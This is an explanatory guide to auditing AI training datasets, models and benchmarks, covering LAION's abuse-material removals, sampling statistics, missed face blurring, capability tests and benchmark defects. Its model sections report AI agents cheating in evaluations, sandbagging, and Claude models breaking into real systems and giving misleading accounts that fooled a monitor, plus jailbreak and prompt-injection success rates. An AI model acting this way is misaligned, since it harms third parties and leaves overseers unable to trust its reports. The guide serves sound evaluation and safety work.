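LAION (2024) announced the new version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. Partner organisations, mainly the Canadian centre and the UK's Internet Watch Foundation, had supplied 16.2 million fingerprints, and Thiel supplied more. LAION compared them with fingerprints of the dataset's images that it had computed in 2023, and removed 2,236 links without opening any of them. It also removed all 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported, though it said that only some led to private information. *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (2026) describes images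 of children from Brazil and Australia in the original dataset, many labelled with names, ages and locations.

LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the links to suspected abuse material, and many of those links were probably dead. But the bound covers only images that the partners already knew about and whose files exactly matched the fingerprints, so it could be correct even if Thiel was right to guess that the true number was two to five times what he had found.

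LAION also complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist a day before publication. The complaint seems fair, because security researchers normally warn the maker first and an earlier release of Re-LAION-5B would probably have been safer for everyone. But it doesn't explain why LAION had not used the fingerprint lists earlier.

### What a clean random sample can show

Suppose an auditor inspects n random items and finds nothing wrong. If a share p of the whole dataset is bad, each item is fine with probability 1 − p, so all n are fine with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that would still give a clean sample 5% of the time, set

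(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

If a random sample of n items contains no bad ones, the auditor can be 95% confident that the share of bad items in the dataset, p, is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It follows from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, since ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small.

For a clean sample of 100,000 items, the bound is 0.003%, which is 384,000 items in a dataset of 12.8 billion. To bring the bound below 1,000 items, the auditor would need a clean sample of more than 38 million.

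The rule also assumes that the auditor picks items at random and recognises every bad one. If the auditor catches only 90% of bad items, the bound for the same sample rises to about 427,000. Dead links also make the bound less reliable, because the missing images may differ from the rest. About 30% of the links Thiel checked no longer worked, and abuse material is more likely than most content to have disappeared.

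A random sample could easily have missed the problem in LAION-5B. LAION removed 2,236 links, about one in every 2.6 million. A random sample of 100,000 links would have contained none of them about 96% of the time, and an auditor would have needed to sample nearly 8 million for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Random samples are good for estimating how common something is, as with the résumés, but finding rare content requires a targeted search.

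### How targeted searches fail

Hash matching compares a short fingerprint of each image (a hash) with a list of hashes of known illegal images. Cryptographic hashes, which LAION used for Re-LAION-5B, are fast to check and almost never flag the wrong image, but changing a single pixel prevents a match. PhotoDNA and other perceptual hashes can also recognise altered copies, but they need the image itself, and checking can be slow. Thiel believed that PhotoDNA allowed five queries a second by default, a rate at which checking all of LAION-5B would take 37 years. Dataset makers can compute hashes most easily when they first download the images, because they already have the files then.

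Hash matching can only find images that are already on a list. Organisations keep adding images to these lists, so a dataset that had no matches in July 2024 may have some today. The release should state which lists the makers used and when, and someone should repeat the search periodically.

Classifiers can find new images, but they make more mistakes. Thiel used one from the child safety organisation Thorn and sent its top results to the Canadian centre for confirmation. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) screened sexual images from the web with Thorn's software before training on them, but acknowledges that pictures of adults shared without their consent might remain. No detector can determine from a picture whether the person in it agreed to its publication.

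Auditors can also easily choose a classifier for the wrong problem. Gadre and colleagues trained theirs to recognise explicit images in general, and it reached 97.4% accuracy on a test set, but none of the four steps in their pipeline checked for matches against lists of known abuse material. Thiel scanned only LAION-5B for his report, as Fortune (2023) noted, so his results don't establish what CommonPool contains, though the two datasets overlap substantially.

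A search for similar images depends on starting with correct examples. If a photograph of a toaster is wrongly included among the confirmed examples, the search will return more toasters, which is why Thiel wanted people to confirm the first matches. A targeted search can show that a dataset contains something, but the number of hits is little help in estimating how much the search missed.

### Skewed or demeaning content

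The auditor should first look for insulting or degrading material, then ask who is missing from the data and how it portrays the people who are in it. Gadre and colleagues cite an earlier audit of LAION-400M that found explicit images and racial slurs. They used a text classifier to remove captions with obscene, sexual or threatening language from their larger dataset, CommonPool.

Filters like these can create a skew of their own. They removed about 3 billion of the 16.8 billion downloaded pairs. A classifier that treats words about sexuality as obscene, for example, might delete ordinary photographs of gay couples along with the pornography. An auditor should therefore inspect random samples of both the removed and the kept pairs, and compare how often each group appears in each.

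Simple counts can show how a dataset is skewed. When Hong and colleagues matched CommonPool's text against a list of famous living people, most of the mentions were of people from the US and the UK. Brach and colleagues report that 89% of the content in their dataset is in English and that ten websites supplied 44% of the records. A developer who wants a model for Indonesian shop owners ought to know about these skews, though neither makes a dataset unfit for release. Counting faces by race or gender is harder, because the software that guesses these traits is itself biased.

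### Overlap with test sets

A model trained on the test questions will score too well. The risk is high for web data, since copies of well-known test images are all over the internet. Gadre and colleagues used a model that recognises near-duplicates, including resized and recoloured copies, to remove about 3% of the images they had downloaded.

On a standard benchmark, the model found 80% of true duplicates, and 90% of the images it flagged were duplicates. If it did equally well on the 16.8 billion downloaded images, it would have missed roughly 100 million near-copies of test images. This estimate is rough because web images differ from the benchmark and the other filters would have removed some of the copies. It still suggests that developers who train on CommonPool should check again for near-copies of images from the tests they plan to report.

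Small datasets have this problem too. Brach and colleagues acknowledge that the test questions in their own case study overlap with the training data.

### Whether the filters worked

Before publishing CommonPool, Gadre and colleagues tested their face detector on 3,293 random images. They reported a recall of 90.53%, meaning the detector found every visible face in that share of the images containing any. They did not estimate how many faces this would leave unblurred in 12.8 billion images.

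The published rates imply that about 528 of the 3,293 images showed faces and that the detector failed on about 50. Those 50 are 1.5% of the 3,293 images, which would be about 190 million images across CommonPool if the same rate holds.

Hong and colleagues ran a commercial detector, Amazon Rekognition, over 100,000 random images and picked out the 1,445 in which it found a face and the curators' detector found none. On inspection, 854 of these showed real people. The rest were drawings or mistakes.

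| | Curators' test | Auditors' test |
|---|---|---|
| Random images | 3,293 | 100,000 |
| What counted as a failure | The detector missed at least one clearly visible face | The detector found no face, but Rekognition did and a person agreed |
| Failures | About 50 | 854 |
| Share of all images | 1.5% | 0.85% |
| Scaled to 12.8 billion images | About 190 million | About 109 million |

Allowing for sampling error, the auditors estimate that 100 to 119 million images have a missed face. They treat this as a lower bound because their definition of a failure is narrower than the curators' and Rekognition misses faces too. The audit is consistent with the curators' measured recall of 90.53%, but it shows that this recall was too low for a dataset of this size. Rekognition's recall on the curators' images was 93.75%, so using it instead would still have left almost 130 million images with a missed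 face.

Most of the missed faces were very small and would be difficult to recognise. But some were clear portraits, and of the 854 images, 52 came with a name and 48 showed a child. The curators had run the detector on images shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels to save computing costs, which probably made small faces harder to find.

A filter can do well on a standard test and badly on real data. The curators checked the face detector for bias on FairFace, a collection of face photographs, and it found the central face in every picture. On CommonPool, the faces it missed were on average smaller and darker than the ones it found, though the auditors measured image brightness, not skin colour, so this is only weak evidence of racial bias. Lee and colleagues saw a similar drop in watermark detectors. One model found 96% of the watermarks in a standard test set but only 52% of those in a sample from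 CommonPool, where most of its detections were false.

The auditor should test each filter on a random sample from the dataset, have people check the results, and multiply the failure rate by the number of items to estimate the total number of failures. CommonPool's curators did all of this except the multiplication.

### The curators' defences

LAION (2023) first responded to the Stanford report by saying that its datasets "offer only links to content on the public web". Gadre and colleagues also published links instead of images. Site owners can still delete a picture, but the curators distribute the captions, including any names in them, and these stay in the table after the picture has gone. CommonPool also includes the location of every face that the detector found. Lee and colleagues add that publishing links shifts the legal responsibility for scraping to the people who download the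 images, who may well assume that the curators have dealt with it.

A related defence is that the material was already public. Hong and colleagues reply that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has no general exemption for public information. California's privacy law has one, but it applies only if a business reasonably believes that the person made the information public or that it appeared in widely distributed media. They argue that an automatic crawler can't form such a belief. That seems right for a leaked document, but less clear for a newspaper photograph. They also concede that California's law probably doesn't cover an academic team that compiles a dataset for non-commercial purposes.

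Both sets of curators said their data was for research, but they had little control over whether it was used that way. CommonPool's licence doesn't forbid commercial use, and Google used LAION data to build the first version of its image generator Imagen, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). Downloaders of Re-LAION-5B are asked to give their affiliation and agree to use the data for research, which is an improvement, although its Apache 2.0 licence also permits commercial use. Curators who want to rely on research use as a safeguard should at least write it into the licence. *E-Waste-Bench* does this for its annotations, and its terms of use forbid specific abuses, such as using the images to find equipment to steal.

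Opt-out tools are the weakest of the defences. Hugging Face, which hosts CommonPool, works with a service that lets people search for their data and request its removal. To use it, people have to suspect they are in a dataset they have probably never heard of. Hong and colleagues describe a person who found their medical records in LAION-5B and was told by a LAION author to contact the website that hosted them. A successful request doesn't remove the data from existing copies or from models trained on them. A removal process is still worth having if it works like that of *E-Waste-Bench*, which logs each request and blocks the source from future collection.

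The best argument for the curators is that openness lets outsiders find problems. Thiel told Hendrix that his team could do the analysis only because LAION had been transparent about its data, and he suspects that other image generators have the same problem in training data that outsiders can't see. Hong and colleagues worry that audits like theirs could push developers towards greater secrecy. These are good reasons not to punish openness, but they don't excuse LAION from checking first, since in 2022 it could have asked the organisations that supplied the fingerprints in 2024.

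## What to check in a model

An auditor can search a dataset item by item but can only sample a model's behaviour under chosen conditions, because the model produces something new for every prompt. A full audit covers the developer's claims, dangerous capabilities, behaviour that nobody asked for, performance for different groups of people, leaks of personal data and the strength of the safeguards. The auditor should also confirm that the version tested is the one due for release and that the test environment works as intended.

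### Claims and intended uses

The auditor first restates each claim about the model so that a test could show it to be false. For example, "works well for customer service" is too vague to test, but it can be restated as "handles at least 90% of refund requests correctly, in English and Spanish", which specifies a task, a pass mark and two languages to sample. The auditor uses the developer's list of intended uses to decide which tests matter most, and adds tests based on its list of foreseeable misuse.

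Developers often don't state what result a model must reach to pass. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model, a version shrunk to cost less to run, performs as well as the original. None of the 16 sources set a threshold in advance for a negligible difference, and ten did not quantify the claim at all.

A claim should also specify the scoring method. Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from one model's text, and the score for the same text on a set of school maths problems rose from 23% to 57%.

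### Dangerous capabilities

Some capabilities are hazardous whatever use the developer intends. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), at Shanghai AI Laboratory, assess five: cyberattack, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. Specialist organisations also test models' biological knowledge and skills, since the same skill might help someone develop a vaccine or make a weapon.

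Evaluators often measure hacking skill with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began with 40 such exercises in February 2025 and later added tests of finding unknown software flaws, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It runs them without its products' safeguards to measure what the underlying model can do.

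These tests can overstate a capability if the model finds a shortcut. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched the logs of its own tests and found agents retrieving published answers online. The tests can also understate a capability if testers run out of time or the model performs worse in an evaluation than elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this second problem as "sandbagging". According to NPR, SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biology skills, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release and reduced the scope of its assessment. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. An auditor should treat "we found no dangerous capability" as weak evidence after so short a test.

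### Behaviour that nobody asked for

A model can complete a task in a way its user would not have accepted. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for this in its hacking exercises, which have rules about what the model may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or probing the test software for the answer. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of the five models at 7.8%, according to The Decoder. These rates are lower bounds, because AISI used another model to detect cheating and it may have missed some.

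An auditor has to read the log of what the model did, because the model's own account isn't enough. When AISI asked models about the cheating afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes planted opportunities to cheat in ten kinds of task. In one, an agent has to use visual clues to work out where a photograph was taken, and a file on the same machine holds the coordinates. Noticing the file is fine, but reading it counts as cheating. The nine agents' average cheating rates ranged from 11% to 78%. These averages hide large differences between tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in every run of the office-work task but in only 2% of the board games.

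The wording of the prompt also affects how often a model cheats. An earlier chess test had asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms. When Phan and colleagues instead asked them to show their ability against other players, cheating fell sharply. Adding "Don't cheat!" to a prompt often lowered the rate but did not reduce it to zero. An auditor who adds such a reminder is testing the model in conditions more favourable to good behaviour than most users will provide, since few will think to include one.

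### Gray Swan's tracker

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of models on 17 benchmarks. One measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it also ranks, though Nvidia's models did badly on cheating and resistance to manipulation.

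Every model faces the same scenarios, so the tracker can show which models cheat more in them. A gap as large as the one between 0.8% and 62.8% would be convincing even with few runs, but smaller gaps need more care. If Gray Swan had run each scenario ten times, 0.8% would mean two cheats in 250 runs, and the true rate could plausibly be from 0.1% to 2.9%. Claude Opus 5.5's 4.1% would mean about ten cheats, with a plausible range of roughly 2% to 7%, so the two ranges would overlap.

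An average over 25 scenarios can also hide where the cheating happens. A model that cheated in 20% of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would average 0.8%. Someone whose work resembled that scenario would want to know the 20% figure.

Three models appear in both the tracker and *CheatBench*:

| Model | Gray Swan: cheating rate in 25 scenarios | Phan and colleagues: average rate in ten kinds of task |
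|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% |

Both tests put Opus 5.5 far ahead of the other two models, which is good evidence of a real difference. The tests rank the other two in opposite orders, and all three rates are higher in *CheatBench*, so none of these numbers is a forecast of how often a model will cheat in an office. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that the agent didn't take the opportunities they planted.

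Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, argues that developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to 0%, because agents meet opportunities to cheat "many times a day in ordinary work". This seems right, since at a rate of 0.8% per opportunity, an agent that met 100 independent opportunities would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once.

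### How many runs a rare behaviour takes

By the rule of three, an auditor needs about 3 ÷ 0.008 = 375 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 0.8% of runs. For a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs, the auditor needs about 30,000. An auditor who stopped after 1,000 would have a 90% chance of missing it. At that rate, a service that handled a million conversations a day would produce about 100 cases in that time.

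Auditors can afford to run 30,000 test conversations with a chatbot. Agents are harder to test because a single run can take hours. At ten hours each, 30,000 runs would take 34 years of running time, and few auditors could pay for that even if they spread the runs across many machines. Auditors of agents therefore need scenarios that make the behaviour more likely, but then they can't tell how often it would happen in ordinary use.

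### Performance across languages and groups

A model can perform well on average and still work badly for a particular group. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) examined a system that uses a language model to extract facts about patients' lives, such as their housing or drug use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories of fact.

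A high overall score can hide poor performance in one language. Suppose a developer tests a model on 950 questions in English and 50 in Indonesian, and it answers 92% of the English questions correctly but only 40% of the Indonesian ones. The overall score is still 89%. The auditor should take a separate sample for each language the developer claims to support, with questions that speakers of the language wrote, since translated questions may miss local spelling, slang and subject matter.

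Each sample also has to be large enough. Zhou and colleagues had 81 notes per category, so where they measured 58%, the true rate could plausibly be between 47% and 69%. Combining language with age, sex and dialect soon creates too many groups to sample them all.

### Adaptive auditing

If experts can check only 50 answers, an auditor would like to look where errors seem to cluster and stop once the result is clear. Ordinary statistical tests don't allow this. An auditor who recalculates the result after every case and stops as soon as it looks significant will eventually "find" a failure in a model that has none.

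Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the audit as a series of bets. The auditor sets a minimum accuracy that the model should reach on every sizeable group of inputs (at least 5% of all inputs in their experiments). Before each case, the auditor picks a group and bets imaginary money that the model falls short of the minimum on that group.

Suppose the minimum is 80% and the auditor bets that the true accuracy is 60%. The auditor starts with 1 unit. A wrong answer was expected 20% of the time under the minimum and 40% under the bet, so it multiplies the money by 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 2. A right answer multiplies it by 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. If the model really is 80% accurate, the average multiplier is

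0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 2 = 1,

so the auditor can't expect to make a profit, whichever groups the auditor picks and whenever the auditor stops. If the model is better than that, the auditor loses money on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of the money ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can check the total after every case, switch groups at will and declare a failure when the total reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. Nine wrong answers in 20 cases would be enough, since 2⁹ × 0.75¹¹ is about 21.6.

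Zhou and colleagues' best-performing version adjusts the size of the bet as results come in. It also spreads the money over different starting points, because an auditor may need time to find the weak group. In their experiments, the method sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 cases.

Passing a model takes longer. The auditor places a separate bet against the claim that this search will eventually find a failure, but only after examining a number of cases chosen in advance. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better than chance at declaring a pass before then. Once the bet begins, it grows when the model scores well in the groups the auditor thinks are weakest, and the model passes when the bet reaches 20.

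A pass means that this auditor didn't find a failure using this search method. In the simulations, auditors who sampled evenly across known groups often passed models that had a serious weakness. An automated auditor that learned from each result was much better at finding it, and on the clinical notes it moved towards the worst categories without being given the categories. The method therefore suits checks for uneven performance across groups, but it helps little with a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs and has no obvious group to search.

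### Personal data from training

Language models can repeat parts of their training text word for word, so a phone number left in the training data may reappear in an answer. An auditor with access to that data can give the model the first half of each record that contains personal details and count how often it supplies the rest. The auditor should run the same test on similar records that the developer kept out of training, because a model can often guess a common surname or an area code. Developers can also add invented records to the data before training and check later whether the model reproduces them.

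If a test of 3,000 records finds no leaks, the leak rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. Gray Swan's tracker also covers data protection, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, but a public benchmark can't easily test for the contents of a private training set. That check falls mainly to the developer, or to an auditor the developer allows to see the data.

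### The strength of safeguards

Safeguards include training a model to refuse harmful requests, filters that block certain answers and monitors that watch for abuse. A single harmful question tests them poorly, because real attackers try again. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models for Cisco. Attacks with one prompt succeeded between 2% and 65% of the time, depending on the model. When the attacker could continue the conversation, the range was 8% to 88%, and the models ranked in a different order. Cisco sells security products, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses, but Gray Swan also found in its tracker that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

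An auditor should report how many attempts the testers made. If 2% of attacks get through and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 15 attempts has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once.

Agents need a further test of whether they follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or email. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a Gray Swan competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 such attacks on 13 models, and every model failed at least some of the time. CAISI, which took part in the research, considers these competitions a unique way to assess security under pressure. In Gray Swan's later tracker, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

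If a model's weights will be released, the auditor has to assume that somebody will switch off the filters and fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. The auditor should repeat the dangerous-capability tests with the filters off and after similar fine-tuning, and base the risk rating on those results. If the modified model gives serious help to someone planning an attack, the developer has to retrain it or keep the weights private, because nobody can recall them after release.

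Most people who download a model don't intend to misuse it, but they don't get the developer's safeguards and have to build any they want themselves. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, told reporters that someone hosting an open-weight model wants to know that "by default, it has reasonable alignment built in". Auditors of open-weight models should therefore also measure how the model behaves with ordinary users when no safeguards are added.

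### Whether the tested version is the released version

Developers and users often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer digits, which makes it cheaper to run, and then rely on tests of the original. Singh's audit suggests that they seldom have enough evidence to do so. Besides the missing pass marks, none of the 16 sources had published the model's answer to each test question for the tasks behind its claim, and five reported too little for anyone to check the claim numerically. Singh doesn't call any of the claims false, and several are probably true.

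A nearly equal score is the usual evidence that a compressed model performs like its original, but the two can still differ on individual questions, because newly wrong and newly right answers largely cancel out. Singh compared 1,707 pairs of published results, each for one compressed model and its original on one task. The typical share of questions whose result changed was 12%, about five times the typical change in the score. In 145 pairs the scores were identical, but in 128 of those the models still got different questions right.

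This matters for safety tests as well as maths. A model and a modified version of it might each refuse 970 of 1,000 harmful requests but fail on different ones. If a developer had written a filter for the original's 30 failures, it would target the wrong requests for the modified version.

Singh's remedy is to test whether the difference is smaller than a margin chosen beforehand. If the true difference is zero, the number of questions needed is roughly

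n = 6.18 × d ÷ m²,

where d is the share of questions whose result changes and m is the margin. The constant comes from allowing a 5% risk of wrongly declaring the versions equivalent and wanting an 80% chance of success. In one comparison of two compressed versions of the same model, d was 17.66%. With a margin of two percentage points, that requires about 2,730 questions, and the test had only 1,000. Halving the margin would quadruple the number. Singh wants developers to state the margin, run this test, report the share of changed results, say whether they had enough questions and publish every answer.

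A developer can also choose between versions of a model on evidence too weak to tell them apart. Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, one of them without some exercises designed to teach the model appropriate boundaries. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs, and staff found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and later concluded that removing the exercises was a mistake that had probably helped make the model unusually misaligned. The tests had not detected a clear difference, which is much weaker evidence than a demonstration that the versions were equally safe.

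For the final check, the auditor can compute a fingerprint of the weights file and compare it with that of the released file. For a hosted model, the auditor should also record the filters, settings and standing instructions used in the tests, since the developer can change any of them without changing the weights.

### The test environment

Testing a capable agent can itself cause harm. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its hacking exercises and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. They were also not told which systems were part of the exercise. In one run, a model published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 real systems installed it. In August, Anthropic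 found a fourth incident among records that its first search had missed.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September, it reported replaying the most serious run with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue the task. The company also said it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's own account.

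Anthropic's pre-release auditing hadn't warned of misalignment this severe, and repeating the same tests would have been an inefficient way to find it. It occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or one in 23,500, so a tester would have needed about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Once Anthropic knew what to look for, it built an exercise with no legitimate solution, and Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models did so in 31% and 33% of runs. Anthropic doesn't know how often such conditions arise in real use. The models also took these actions only after writing that their surroundings were in some way fake, which was true in this exercise.

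A model's explanations can also mislead the software that checks its behaviour. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident, but about 50% when it was given the actions without the model's reasoning. An auditor who uses a model as a grader should run it both with and without the audited model's reasoning.

AISI had a similar problem when it accidentally gave a model an impossible task. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. Before a test begins, someone should try to reach the internet from inside the test machine, confirm that the task has a permitted solution and write down which systems the model may touch. Someone should also watch the logs while the test runs. Anthropic now sets requirements for outside partners that run its unreleased models without safeguards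 against hacking.

### Whether results carry over to real use

Many researchers doubt that test results are a good guide to how a model behaves in use. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations become less accurate as testers move from single models to groups of agents, because there are more sources of variation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed. Models may also behave better when they detect a test.

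One way to improve pre-release tests is to make them more like real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after one of the user's messages and had the unreleased model write the next reply. They then compared the rates of bad replies with the rates after release, using about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. For behaviours that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's usual tests with deliberately difficult prompts.

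The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating, where the predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as in the previous model, mostly because many rates did, so it is useful for spotting changes. The method needs records of earlier conversations, but Williams and colleagues found that a public collection of chats also gave useful, though weaker, predictions.

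Auditors can also check whether the model recognises that it is being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model says it may be in a test, both in safety evaluations and in real use. The rates were similar except in tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, where the model sometimes pointed out the attempt. This check misses any suspicion that the model doesn't write down. In *CheatBench*, agents that voiced such a suspicion cheated no less often than the others, so recognising a test doesn't always improve behaviour.

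Conrad Stosz of the research non-profit Transluce told NPR that evaluations are still among the best evidence the industry has about safety. Alex Mallen, who had doubted how far results apply outside the test, thinks there is now strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

The objection applies most to a low failure rate presented as a forecast. It applies less to a failure that testers have found, because the model has shown that it can behave that way and the developer can look for the cause. Simulated conversations are a good way to check a chatbot for common faults, but they would probably have missed Anthropic's incidents, because ordinary chats contain nothing like a 30-hour hacking exercise with no solution. For agents, auditors still have to invent the extreme situations themselves, and an audit should list the ones they tried.

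## What to check in benchmarks, code and papers

A fault in a benchmark can do more damage than a fault in one model, because it distorts the results of everyone who later uses the benchmark. An auditor testing a model before release usually relies on somebody else's questions and grading code, and seldom has time to check them. Researchers publish code, prompts and logs so that others can verify their work, but these also need checking because they may contain a working password, a participant's address or usable instructions for an attack.

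### Defects in benchmarks

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Developers commonly report some of these benchmarks when they release a model, and the rest came from papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. One agent downloads a benchmark and lists where its instructions, test files and reference answers are. Another reads the files for each task, looks for three types of defect, rates each defect as major or minor, cites the file that shows it and suggests a fix.

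- **Gaps in the task specification.** The instructions leave out something that the grader requires. For example, a task says to sort some records, but the test accepts only one particular order that the instructions never mention.
- **Fragile environments.** The computer set up for the task doesn't match the instructions. For example, the instructions tell the agent to look through a project's history with a tool that nobody installed.
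- **Brittle graders.** The test rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones. For example, a program fails because its output lacks a final line break. Wrong answer keys also belong here.

The agent found major defects, which Wang and colleagues define as making a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of the tasks, and only minor defects in another 15.1%. The rate of major defects was 13.2% in maths and 14.1% in coding, but 41.5% in medicine and 42.2% in safety and alignment. The defects in maths problems were mostly unclear instructions. In safety benchmarks, about half of the defects were in the grading, which often depends on another language model's judgement. The defects in safety benchmarks are a problem for pre-release audits, because auditors need those benchmarks most.

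The agent can also be wrong, so Wang and colleagues compared its findings with human judgements. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, had independently published fixes that covered 21 substantive defects. Given recordings of past attempts at the tasks, the agent found 14 of the 21, or 17 counting partial matches. Reviewers also examined 56 major findings from 12 benchmarks, fully confirming 73% and at least partly confirming 91%. If the 73% held for all the benchmarks, a rough estimate is that 19% of tasks would have a major defect. The true share could be higher because the agent misses some defects.

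Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of fixing software bugs, and changed some models' rankings. An agent that sees the failed attempts might call any hard task defective, but Wang and colleagues tested for this and concluded that failures did not explain the extra findings. Even so, a benchmark's makers should have a person review each finding before they delete a task, or they may remove the hard questions.

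Many benchmark makers do much less than this. Cao, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 672 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2025. About 46% had no quality checks, and 79.8% had no measures against contamination, which happens when a model has already seen the questions or answers. Practice is improving, though, as the number of new benchmarks with manual checks rose from 84 in 2024 to 193 in 2025.

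### Contamination on leaderboards

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, looked for contamination in nine benchmark set-ups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI agents. Answers could reach an agent if the model saw them in training, if the agent found them online during the test, or if the test software put them in the prompt by mistake. The team rated each of these three routes as open, partly open, closed or unknown for each set-up.

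None of the 27 ratings was "closed", but Yang and colleagues required complete evidence for that rating, and such evidence is rarely available. They confirmed leaks in four set-ups, all through the test software, and three of these were still present in the current version. They did not establish that any agent in the audited set-ups had found answers online, though this would often have been possible. Of the 40 web searches they ran for 20 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, seven led directly to the solution.

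It is harder to show that contamination raises scores. Yang and colleagues asked two models which files need to be changed to fix a bug, using 100 benchmark tasks and 100 similar bugs from the same software projects that were not in the benchmark. GPT-4.1 scored 71% on the benchmark tasks and 61% on the others, but the 95% confidence interval for the gap ran from −3 to +23 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance rather than memorisation. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many pairs.

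An auditor should report which routes are open, without subtracting a guessed amount from the score. Benchmark makers can limit the problem by keeping some questions private. NeurIPS (2026) allows this if the published part of the dataset is the paper's main contribution.

### Rollout Cards

A score also depends on which runs are counted and how answers are scored. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 60, fails 30 and crashes on ten. Its score is 60% if crashes count as failures and 67% if the testers drop them. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for training and testing agents. None reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs next to the headline score. Masters and colleagues also rescored saved answers, changing only the scoring rule. Scores moved by up to 20.9 percentage points, and some models changed rank.

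They propose that researchers publish a rollout card with each result. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, and the card records the task, the agent's actions, the responses it got, the timings and any failures. It also includes the scoring rules and a "drops manifest" that lists what each score left out. Later researchers can then use the card to answer questions that the original team did not ask. Masters and colleagues re-examined the published records of GAP, a test of whether agents use tools safely, and found that 20.6% of the responses it had certified as safe came with forbidden tool calls.

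Fuller logs can also expose more private information, since the log of an agent that sorts someone's email will contain the email. The card therefore states whether the authors published the full record, a redacted or access-controlled one, or only a description, and, if they withheld anything, why.

### Code and paper files

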